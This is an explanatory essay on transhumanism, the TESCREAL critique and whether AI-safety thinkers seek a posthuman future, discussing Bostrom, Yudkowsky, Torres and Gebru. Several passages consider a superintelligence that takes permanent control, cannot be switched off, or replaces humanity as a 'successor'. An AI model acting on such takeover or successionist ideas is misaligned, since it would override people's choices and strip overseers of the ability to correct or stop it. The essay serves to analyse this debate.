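# Posthuman aspirations and opposition to transhumanism among AI-risk thinkers

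## What does it mean to want humanity to become posthuman?

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any human alive today. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free, and helped, to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Both ideas predate the current alarm about artificial intelligence (AI), but they have recently become part of the dispute over it. Critics of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, often say that the people who warn about AI want humanity to become posthuman. These people, called AI-risk thinkers here, argue publicly that advanced AI could kill, replace or permanently disempower humanity. Some of them are transhumanists and some detest transhumanism, so the critics' claim needs careful wording before anyone can test it.

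### The basic terms

Human enhancement is technology that raises a healthy person's abilities or lifespan above the normal range. For example, a drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to learn a textbook overnight. In a history of transhumanism, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists genetic testing of embryos, drugs for concentration and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine among the enhancements that already existed or were at most a few decades away.

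Enhancement comes in degrees, and no sharp line marks the point where an enhanced human becomes a posthuman. The clear cases lie far out. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, describes posthumans as free from disease, ageing and inevitable death, with much greater powers of thought and wide freedom over the form of their bodies. A woman of four hundred in perfect health who remembers everything she has read and finds her way in the dark by echolocation would qualify. (The "critical posthumanism" of the humanities is something else. As Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains, it questions what humanism meant by "human" and does not concern itself with building a posthuman future.)

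Mind uploading would move a human mind into a computer. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, an uploaded schoolteacher would wake as software, with her memories and personality, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. According to More, most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state consists in the causal role it plays, so silicon could play that role as well as neurons do. They still disagree about whether the schoolteacher herself would have survived.

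Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. A single system that could stand in for an accountant, a translator, a laboratory chemist and most other people who do mental work would qualify. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

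Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including mathematics and military strategy. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every mental task could design an even better machine, since designing machines is itself a mental task, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

### Organised transhumanism and the first warnings about AI

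The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself while remaining human. He did not build a movement on the idea, and Max More reports that the later movement coined the word independently.

That movement took shape around *Extropy Magazine*, which More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988 ("extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy). In 1990 More published the essay that gave transhumanism its modern sense, the effort to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. The Extropy Institute followed in 1992, and its email list became the place where people argued about uploading, life extension and thinking machines. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they hoped would be more academically respectable and open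 to people of any politics. It was never large, and Bostrom put its membership at about 3,000.

Members of this circle were among the first to write at length about the danger of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had looked forward to the singularity, the moment when self-improving AI transforms the world very quickly. The philosopher Émile Torres recounts in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky began to worry that it might destroy humanity instead. Yudkowsky came to argue that simple rules for an AI, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Critics read this definition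 as building a posthuman goal into AI safety. Bostrom ranked superintelligence high on his list of such risks.

People outside the transhumanist movement shared the worry. In 2000, for example, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for an end to all work on AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Still, the history explains why transhumanists are so prominent among the founders of AI safety. It is much weaker evidence about someone who started to worry in 2023 after using a chatbot.

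### TESCREAL and the charge

Torres, a former member of the longtermist movement, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper on the ideas behind the race to AGI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) presents it as a way to avoid repeating seven long words: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

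Ozy Brennan defines several of the TESCREAL movements in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the concept. Extropianism and cosmism are near-synonyms for the belief that humans should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman mind. Singularitarianism is the belief that humans will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism is the community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to help people reason better and make better decisions. Effective altruists use reason and evidence to improve the world as much as they can, and longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

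In Torres's version of the charge, AI "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster, share a vision of a posthuman civilisation spread among the stars. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to wreck it. On this account, when doomers talk of saving humanity, that civilisation is a large part of what they want to save.

Gebru and Torres trace the drive for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Torres notes that Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's history of transhumanism instead traces the movement to Enlightenment humanism, and he writes that transhumanists condemn the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century.

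Torres (2025) has since made the charge more harshly, accusing Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda under concern about AI safety. Jacobin (2025) takes up Torres's argument that many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a future in which superintelligent digital beings replace biological humans. That accusation concerns the people building AGI, but readers can easily extend it to the people who want to stop them.

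Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The definitions support this objection, since only three of the seven mention enhancement or posthumans. Singularitarianism is a forecast, which a person can make while dreading the outcome, and the other three are about reasoning well, doing good and caring about the future. Gebru herself said in the Truthdig conversation that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist. Yet Torres calls anyone with links to more than one of the seven a "TESCREAList", so an effective altruist who is also a longtermist qualifies without having any opinion about posthumans.

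### Four claims that the charge runs together

"Wanting a posthuman future" can mean at least four things. Someone who fears AI can accept or reject any of them:

| Claim | What it asserts | Someone who fears AI and accepts it | Someone who fears AI and rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | People may enhance themselves if they choose. | Wants longevity drugs on sale and superintelligence banned. | Wants a ban on genetic enhancement as well as on superintelligence. |
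| Aspiration | It would be good if humanity, or those who wish it, became posthuman. | Hopes for posthuman descendants and fears that AI will kill us before we have any. | Thinks ordinary human life is good enough and fears that AI will end it. |
| Loss | Never becoming posthuman would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. | Fears AI above all because extinction would close off the posthuman future. | Fears AI because it could kill eight billion people. |
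| Replacement | It would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place. | Would accept a worthy successor and fears that companies are building a worthless one. | Regards any AI successor as a disaster. |

The replacement claim is the one that alarms people, and it does not follow from any of the others. The permission claim is about what people may do to themselves. It usually rests on each person's authority over their own body and life, which an AI that took humanity's place without asking would override for everyone at once. The Transhumanist Declaration, a founding document of the World Transhumanist Association, supports permission without calling for replacement. In the text that Bostrom reprints, its signatories favour wide personal choice over enhancement and also want the reduction of existential risks to be an urgent, well-funded priority. They care about the well-being of future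 artificial minds too, but that is very different from wanting those minds to replace humanity.

The aspiration claim goes further, since it says that becoming posthuman would be good, but it is a hope about people and their descendants. Parents who want their daughter to grow up stronger and cleverer than they are do not want a stronger and cleverer stranger to take her place. The aspiration supports replacing humanity only if one also believes that what matters is how much intelligence or happiness the future contains, regardless of whose it is. Some people believe this, but a transhumanist can want longer and better lives for human beings without believing it.

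The loss claim is the strongest of the three. It implies the aspiration claim, because missing a future can only be a catastrophe if that future would have been good, but not the other way around. One can hope that people will some day live on Mars without thinking that a humanity that stays on Earth is as badly off as an extinct one. Taken alone, the loss claim is a reason to fear replacement, because an AI that killed everyone would prevent humanity from becoming posthuman. Seeing replacement as avoiding that loss requires the extra premise that the AI's own future counts as a substitute.

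In a 2025 paper on extinction by superintelligence, Torres similarly distinguishes "further-loss" views, on which extinction is bad partly because of everything that would then never exist, from "pro-extinctionist" views, on which it would be better for humanity to be gone. A further-loss view need not be a posthuman one, since someone may mourn the trillions of people who would never be born and picture them all as ordinary human beings.

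Mind uploading blurs the line between humanity becoming posthuman and humanity being replaced. Suppose that everyone chose to upload. A functionalist would say that humanity had become posthuman. Someone who thinks that the scan kills the person and leaves a copy behind would say that software had replaced humanity, with humanity's consent. They would disagree about personal identity, not about whether people matter. Some of the suspicion that posthumanists are content to see humans disappear comes from this disagreement.

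Critics can fairly answer that people who hold one of these claims often come to accept the next, even though the first does not imply it. That may be true of particular thinkers, but only what they have said can show whether it is.

### A worked example

Take a woman who wants to live for 500 years, would not mind if nobody else did, and wants superintelligence banned.

She presumably accepts the permission claim, at least for life extension, or she would think her own plan wrong. Not caring whether others join her gives her no reason to stop them.

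She holds the aspiration only in its thin form. She has no hopes for humanity as a whole, but she thinks living for 500 years would be good for her, and she would find it hard to deny that it would be good for others who want it. It is arguable whether this makes her a would-be posthuman. Five hundred years is about four times the longest human life on record, but if her body and mind were otherwise ordinary, many people would call her an enhanced human rather than a posthuman.

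She rejects the loss claim outright. She would not consider it a catastrophe if everyone else kept dying at eighty or ninety forever.

Supporting the ban doesn't prove that a person rejects the replacement claim, since she could oppose superintelligence only because today's companies would build a poor successor. If she has the usual reason, that superintelligence might kill people or push them aside, then she does reject replacement, and her wish for a long life gives her no reason to accept it. Someone who plans to be alive in five centuries has more to lose than most. The ban may well reduce her own chance of living that long, because a superintelligence might have cured ageing in time for her, but she accepts this to lower the risk of everyone dying much sooner.

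## Is a posthuman goal built into the idea of existential risk?

Gebru and Torres think that the field of AI safety grew out of a posthuman ambition for humanity, and that this ambition is part of what the field's founders meant by "existential risk". If they are right, a woman who wants to live for 500 years but has no such ambition for humanity could spend her career in AI safety working towards a posthuman future without wanting one.

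### The critics' argument

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, starts with the early transhumanists, who wanted to re-engineer humanity, exploit the resources of the universe and build planet-sized computers that would simulate trillions of people. This required very advanced genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which Torres takes to include superintelligence). The transhumanists soon realised that the same technologies could kill everyone, through malice or by accident. The obvious remedy was to ban them, as Bill Joy proposed, but a ban would also have ruled out the posthuman future. Torres says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable. They and others came to focus on superintelligence because they saw it as both the best route to utopia and the greatest threat to it.

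The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe is any outcome in which a posthuman civilisation never comes about.
2. AI safety exists to stop superintelligence from causing an existential catastrophe.
3. An "aligned" superintelligence is one that does not cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Therefore an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about a posthuman civilisation, and the goal of AI safety is to build it.

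A later article, *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), describes what alignment would mean in practice for people who think this way. Most of them want to become posthuman themselves, so an aligned superintelligence would help them merge with machines and upload their minds.

Gebru and Torres make the historical case in their 2024 paper, which Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarises for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" because the same prominent people predict both. They note that these people warn of existential risk but believe the potential benefits are worth it.

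Torres limits the claim to the aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived", meaning as early researchers like Yudkowsky conceived it. Torres calls these aims broadly "pro-extinctionist", a label that depends on whether posthumans would be our replacements or ourselves. Torres reports having belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 (*The Media Is Failing Us*, 2026). This makes Torres a good witness to what the founders' circle believed in those years, but a less useful one on the many people who have taken up AI safety since.

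### Bostrom's two definitions

We can check the first premise against Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which counts a risk as existential if it could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not include the word "posthuman", so the premise depends on what this potential is for, which Bostrom's classification of existential risks makes fairly clear.

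He sorts the risks into four kinds. A "bang" is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", human life goes on but something permanently thwarts humanity's potential "to develop into posthumanity". In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value. Three of the four are therefore ways of failing to become posthuman or doing it badly. In a footnote, he defines posthumanity as a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings", with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives.

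Another passage supports the critics more strongly. To estimate our chances of creating a posthuman world, Bostrom suggests adding up the probabilities of all the disasters and subtracting the total from one. This calculation works only if every future is either a disaster or posthuman, which leaves no room for a good future with ordinary people. He also considers whether a smooth transition to posthumanity would count as a major existential risk if it took eighty years, since nearly everyone alive today would die before it came. He leaves that question open because the answer depends on whether "desirable" means desirable for the people now living.

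But in the same paper, Bostrom gave little practical weight to missing out on posthumanity. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. The main AI disaster he describes is a bang in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. An opponent of all human enhancement would fear that as much as he does.

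At the Truthdig event, Torres said Bostrom first defined existential risk "in terms of transhumanism" and broadened the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations. This fairly describes the 2002 classification, but not the definition itself.

Bostrom revised the scheme in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He now defined an existential risk as one that threatens "premature extinction" or the drastic and permanent destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". In the classification, he replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum achievable. He calls the outcome "permanent stagnation" if humanity survives but never reaches that stage, and "flawed realisation" if it gets there but makes dismal use of its powers.

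The change to technological maturity is real but smaller than it looks. A technologically mature civilisation could enhance its members' bodies and run uploaded minds on computers, so it would have the means to become posthuman, though it would not have to. Bostrom argues elsewhere that becoming posthuman could be very good for us, but here he defends technological maturity on broader grounds. He argues that great capabilities could produce great value of many kinds, and that since we may not yet know what is most valuable, we should keep our options open.

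### Ord and the Center for AI Safety

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He suggests thinking of this potential as the set of all futures still open to us. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent we might give rise to, so the potential he wants to protect includes posthuman futures as well as futures of ordinary humans. The definition alone implies that we should not close off the best futures, whatever they turn out to be, but not that humanity must become posthuman.

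In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention potential, so a person could sign it whether they hope for posthuman descendants or want to outlaw them. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

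### A billion years of ordinary human life

A test case shows the differences. Suppose that ten billion healthy people live on Earth at any one time. They live for about eighty years, never go to war and never use human enhancement. After a billion years the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and their civilisation ends.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. This one is clearly a plateau. Whether it is also a catastrophe depends on which definition we use and on why nobody became posthuman.

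| Definition | Each generation could enhance itself but decides not to | Science stalls, so enhancement stays out of reach | A world government forbids enhancement and nobody can ever remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Unclear. Nobody has thwarted their potential, but they never become posthuman. | Catastrophe. Bostrom lists "technological arrest" as a crunch. | Catastrophe. Bostrom's own example is rule by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement. |
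| Bostrom, 2013 | Not stagnation if they are technologically mature. It could be flawed realisation if they waste their powers. | Catastrophe, because they never reach technological maturity. | Catastrophe if the ban keeps them from technological maturity. Otherwise it depends on how much good the ban prevents. |
| Ord, 2020 | No catastrophe while they can still change their minds. | Catastrophe only if better futures were open to them and something closed those futures off. | Catastrophe if the ban rules out most of the best futures. |
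| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | No catastrophe, because AI did not kill them. | The same. | The same. |

The critics' first premise therefore fits Bostrom's 2002 scheme quite well. A civilisation whose science stalls could live in peace for a billion years, with nobody oppressed or unhappy, and still fall in the same broad category as human extinction, which many people would find absurd.

The reasoning behind it is partly arithmetic. A peaceful civilisation of ten billion people at a time, each living eighty years, would contain about 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. At the Truthdig event, Torres cited a longtermist estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, a figure that relies on running minds on computers. The peaceful civilisation would contain about one life for every 10⁴¹ in that estimate. If the value of a future is the number of good lives in it, a billion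 years of peace is barely better than immediate extinction. But someone who doesn't think value adds up this way can consider the same billion years a triumph.

A superintelligence might enforce the ban on enhancement while looking after everyone kindly. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a related case, in which a badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely. He suggests that, unless it were quite limited, the superintelligence would itself count as a form of posthumanity, and the outcome would be a shriek. So "a posthuman future" in the 2002 paper could include a world where every human is exactly like us.

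### Does a safe AI have to deliver utopia?

Even if we accept the first premise as Torres states it, the conclusion still needs a step from not causing a catastrophe to bringing about utopia. A superintelligence could spend ten years helping doctors to cure diseases and then shut down when people asked it to. It would have killed nobody and closed off no future, and most people would call it a success, but on Torres's account it would be "misaligned" because it had not built a posthuman civilisation.

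Torres can reasonably answer that the founders expected superintelligence to become too powerful for people to switch off, so that its goals would determine the future permanently. If such a machine controlled everything forever and never allowed a posthuman civilisation, it would have prevented one. The inference is therefore much stronger for an AI that takes permanent control than for one that remains a tool.

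The third premise is also open to dispute. In the glossary to *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) define alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want it to do, and add that people disagree about the meaning of "what we want". An AI aligned in this sense would deliver a posthuman civilisation only to people who wanted one. If it were aligned with a community of Amish farmers, it would leave them to their farming.

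### Fearing extinction without the loss claim

Someone who works only to prevent extinction does not need to believe that never becoming posthuman would be a loss. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That is reason enough to work on the problem, even for someone who gives no thought to later generations.

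If the risk were only one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be eight. Someone who devoted her career to that risk would need another reason, such as the loss of an enormous future. But Brennan points out that hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is that small and has rearranged their life around it for the sake of future digital minds. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI within decades and think the danger is substantial.

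Torres also fears technological catastrophe while rejecting the posthuman goal. In passages Brennan quotes, Torres writes that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and calls for slowing or halting innovation. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Even among transhumanists, the loss claim was not always prominent. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* in the late 2000s, recalls that people there mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, and not much about sacrificing people today for imaginary future ones. Torres, whom Sirius interviewed for *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, replied that this sounded right.

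The loss claim affects which solutions a person can accept. Someone who only wants to avoid extinction could be satisfied with a permanent ban on superintelligence. A person who holds the loss claim could support a long pause, but would have to regard a permanent ban as a catastrophe if it closed off every route to posthumanity. The critics are right that this matters, and a person's opinion of a permanent ban is better evidence of a posthuman goal than their use of the phrase "existential risk".

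### Whether a field inherits its founders' goals

Francis Galton founded eugenics and introduced regression, one of the basic tools of statistics. A hospital statistician who uses regression to predict which patients will need intensive care has not adopted Galton's plans for human breeding. Founders' aims can last only if something carries them forward, such as a rule people still follow or an institution that still pursues them.

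A posthuman goal may be among the assumptions that people in the debate share. Brennan distinguishes what people believe from the premises of their conversations, and thinks the TESCREAL concept is useful for describing the premises. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this with American politics, where a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on elections and free speech, whatever else they disagree about. But people can join a conversation without accepting all of its premises, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

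Critics have sometimes made the inference too quickly. When Bengio cited Bostrom in a 2023 piece about rogue AI, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). She told the Truthdig audience that Bengio had not previously belonged to the bundle. But citing Bostrom does not show that Bengio thinks a future without posthumans would be a catastrophe.

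Bristow and colleagues put the question better by borrowing the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice, which everyone recognises in outline, and the particular conceptions of justice that people argue over. Similarly, the general concept of AI safety has many conceptions. The ideas that Gebru and Torres criticise belong to one of these, with its own view of AGI's place in human history, and others can reject it and develop a better one. Bristow and colleagues leave open how far the criticised ideas have shaped the field, and note that Gebru and Torres themselves are uncertain how many AI developers and researchers endorse those ideas.

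Torres's phrase "as traditionally conceived" fits this distinction well because it limits the argument to the founders' conception and leaves open how much of that conception survives.

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety neglects racism because of the field's intellectual roots in eugenics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample from leading conferences mention race. That is strong evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that the field's origins caused it, and a field can neglect race without having a posthuman goal. The paper also describes the safety frameworks that leading AI companies have published. These frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, all of which a company could guard against even if no human were ever enhanced.

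The critics' best reply is that money and institutions advance the posthuman goal whatever individual employees believe. An engineer with no opinion about posthumans can still work on a project that someone else chose in order to bring them about. In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. They name current and former billionaires who together put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had funded DeepMind, and that Anthropic got most of its early money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency billionaire. Torres added that Bostrom's institute at Oxford had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

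This is a serious argument about the companies that build AGI, but it is harder to apply to the people who want to stop them. If funding had carried a posthuman goal into these opponents' organisations, we would expect them to be reluctant to give up superintelligence permanently. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a similar complaint that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, so humanists should take the lead. But someone with friends or shares in an AI company has a reason to oppose a ban whatever she thinks of posthumans.

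One prominent counterexample is the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest effective-altruist funder, gave the center millions of dollars. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies for imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs, and warns that they might risk human extinction to create it.

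## Which AI-risk thinkers openly want a posthuman future?

Hendrycks does not want a cosmos full of blissful AIs, but some of the best-known people who warn about AI openly want humanity to become posthuman. The clearest cases are Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. All three have explained their reasons at length.

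### Yudkowsky's simplified humanism

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that transhumanism is ordinary humanism without the exceptions. He starts with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway track and a 45-year-old man whose illness will not kill him but will make his life much worse. Nearly everyone agrees that we should save the girl and cure the man. The obvious principle in both cases is that life and health are good, while death and sickness are bad.

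Yudkowsky then applies the principle to older people. If it is good to pull a child off the tracks, it is also good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, once medicine can do it, and to restore a 120-year-old to full vigour if she starts to feel frail. He thinks there is no age at which another year of healthy life stops being good, and that anyone who disagrees has to name the age and explain why it stops there.

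Yudkowsky treats intelligence the same way. If lead poisoning threatened to lower a nine-year-old boy's IQ from 120 to 110, we should protect him. If his sister had an IQ of 110 and a safe treatment could raise it to 120, Yudkowsky sees no reason why 120 would be better for the boy but not for her. The example challenges anyone who approves of medicine, such as protecting the boy, but objects to enhancement, such as helping his sister.

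Yudkowsky's argument begins with a child on a railway track, but he accepts that the principle has no upper limit. It applies to lifespans of 500 years or a million, and to minds beyond the human range, so it extends to posthumans. The argument covers only what would be good if it were possible, and he leaves the question of what is possible to science.

Porter, a critic of transhumanism, thinks its supporters claim that it continues humanism and other respected traditions partly to reassure people who find it too radical. That may be their motive, but the claim could still be correct.

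### Do good things have limits?

A more serious objection is that some things are good only up to a point. A doctor should warm a patient whose temperature has fallen to 35°C, but she should stop at 37°C, because the body works best at about that temperature and more warmth would harm it. Even if we should prevent such a good from falling below the normal level, it does not follow that we should raise it above that level.

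Intelligence might be such a good. Yudkowsky is probably right about the boy's sister, since most parents would accept the ten points if the treatment were safe. But we can infer little from this about minds far outside the human range, where nobody knows whether there is an optimum.

The argument about lifespan is stronger. A healthy woman of 95 who wants to see her great-grandson's wedding next year has the same kind of reason to go on living as she had at 45. There may be social reasons against very long lives, since a dictator might rule for 600 years or a crowded world might have room for fewer children, but they don't show that another year would be bad for her.

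The argument also leaves out consent. Yudkowsky's rule is that if you can improve someone's health, you should. Taken literally, this would let a doctor slip a longevity drug to a patient who had refused it. Yudkowsky could easily add a consent requirement, but that would be an exception in a philosophy whose appeal is that it has none.

### Fun theory

Yudkowsky's fun theory addresses the worry that a very long life could become unbearably dull. It is his attempt to work out what would make life worth living once people no longer had to struggle to survive. According to LessWrong's *Fun theory*, an entry on the rationalist community's main website, the theory aims to preserve our curiosity while preventing the boredom that could follow if enhanced minds ran out of challenges.

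Yudkowsky's summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), is written as advice for writers who want to imagine a utopia that people would enjoy living in. He says life should keep offering new things to learn. Someone who becomes smarter gets bored sooner but can also take on problems they couldn't have understood before, so people should keep growing more intelligent. They should grow fast enough to make sense of their past experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence.

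Several of Yudkowsky's laws would please critics of transhumanism. He writes that changing minds is far more fraught than changing bodies or surroundings, so we should prefer small mental changes to large ones. He thinks people should plan their own futures and not be pawns of more powerful beings. He also warns against offering people artificially perfect romantic partners, because dealing with other people is much of what makes life interesting.

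Another law is that human minds should not have to compete on a level field with vastly superior ones. This is hard to reconcile with free choice about enhancement. If half the people in a town become enormously more intelligent, the other half will have to live among vastly superior minds whether they like it or not. Yudkowsky suggests that we could either alter people so that they don't mind being unnecessary or keep the superior minds well away from them. Altering people would be a large mental change of the kind he warns against, and keeping the superior minds away would mean dividing the town.

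### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Yudkowsky asks why good things should stop at the human limit. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as someone who far exceeds the present human range in at least one of three general capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, or feeling. By this definition, someone who stayed healthy for 500 years would be posthuman even if her mind were ordinary.

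Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He acknowledges that other posthuman lives would be horrible, as some human lives are. He sets aside whether enhancement is feasible, what it would cost, how dangerous it would be and what it would do to society. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still oppose enhancement, perhaps because she expects it to create a ruling caste.

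He illustrates the idea by describing a person's gradual change. At first she concentrates better and hears more in music. By her 170th birthday she is stronger than ever and speaks a language descended from English that can express thoughts no present human could have. She also works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

Bostrom first argues from the preferences of the people best placed to judge. In one American survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth giving up smoking, alcohol and stress to do so. Bostrom suspects that people play down their wish to live when the question sounds like a game. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not have given up any of their remaining time for excellent health. He also observes that gifted musicians usually seem at least as keen to improve as people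 with no ear for music. If people near the top of the human range still want more, he argues, it would be odd if everything beyond that range were worthless.

This is reasonable evidence that more would be good, but only within the range people have experienced. A 90-year-old patient can't tell us what being 900 would be like. Bostrom admits in a footnote that some people may have become highly skilled because they wanted it unusually badly to begin with. He also accepts that wanting something does not prove it is good.

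His second argument is about values we cannot yet grasp. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, he compares us to chimpanzees, which cannot understand what it is like to have human ambitions or a human philosophy. The 2008 essay uses the example of romantic love, which baffles a young child. Perhaps emotions that only posthumans could feel would baffle us in the same way.

Bostrom puts the point more formally. The set of ways of living open to posthumans is enormously larger than the set open to beings with human capacities, so it would be surprising if the best lives all fell within the smaller set. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something valuable.

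A larger set of possible lives also contains more terrible ones. Bostrom can reply that we would not have to choose those, but we would need a way to identify them. A tribe can send a scout to the sea who will come back and describe it in words they understand, but someone who has become posthuman might be unable to explain her new life to us. Her enthusiasm for it could also be an effect of the change, so it might not show that the life is good.

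In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is a better state than present humanity. He thinks Bostrom has given the most developed argument that it is better, but that this argument fails. Bostrom's comparison of human and posthuman life does seem to support the weaker claim that posthuman life is worth investigating.

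### Would the posthuman still be you?

Even if posthuman lives are good, it might not be good for us to have them. Bostrom's example is an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, who might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But if a scientist turned Bloggs into Haydn, with Haydn's memories and personality in place of his own, Bloggs would arguably be dead.

Bostrom replies that becoming posthuman need not be like this. Curing a woman's ageing while she sleeps would not replace her with somebody else. For changes to the mind, he lists conditions under which the case for survival is strongest:

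- The change adds or improves capacities without removing any, and she can still use the old ones.
- It happens gradually, and she freely and competently chooses each step.
- She keeps her memories, along with many of her basic desires and personal relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her own life.

He does not think every condition has to hold. We don't ask so much of people who emigrate or change their religion, and a baby changes more in growing up than most of them do. He asks why continuing to develop until we became posthuman would be a kind of death if growing up is not.

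The comparison with childhood is a good answer to anyone who thinks that great change always destroys a person, but it is less convincing as a reason to make the change. Unlike a child who never grows up, an adult who stays human isn't missing a life that anyone else has ever had.

Some people would still have good reason to refuse to become posthuman. Bostrom imagines that Mr Bloggs is deeply devoted to Mrs Bloggs, who very much wants him not to do it. If staying loyal to her matters enough to him, becoming posthuman would be bad for him, however clever and healthy it made him.

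Bostrom's main political safeguard is free choice. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) says that transhumanists would normally also let parents choose enhancements for their children. An embryo cannot consent to its parents' choice.

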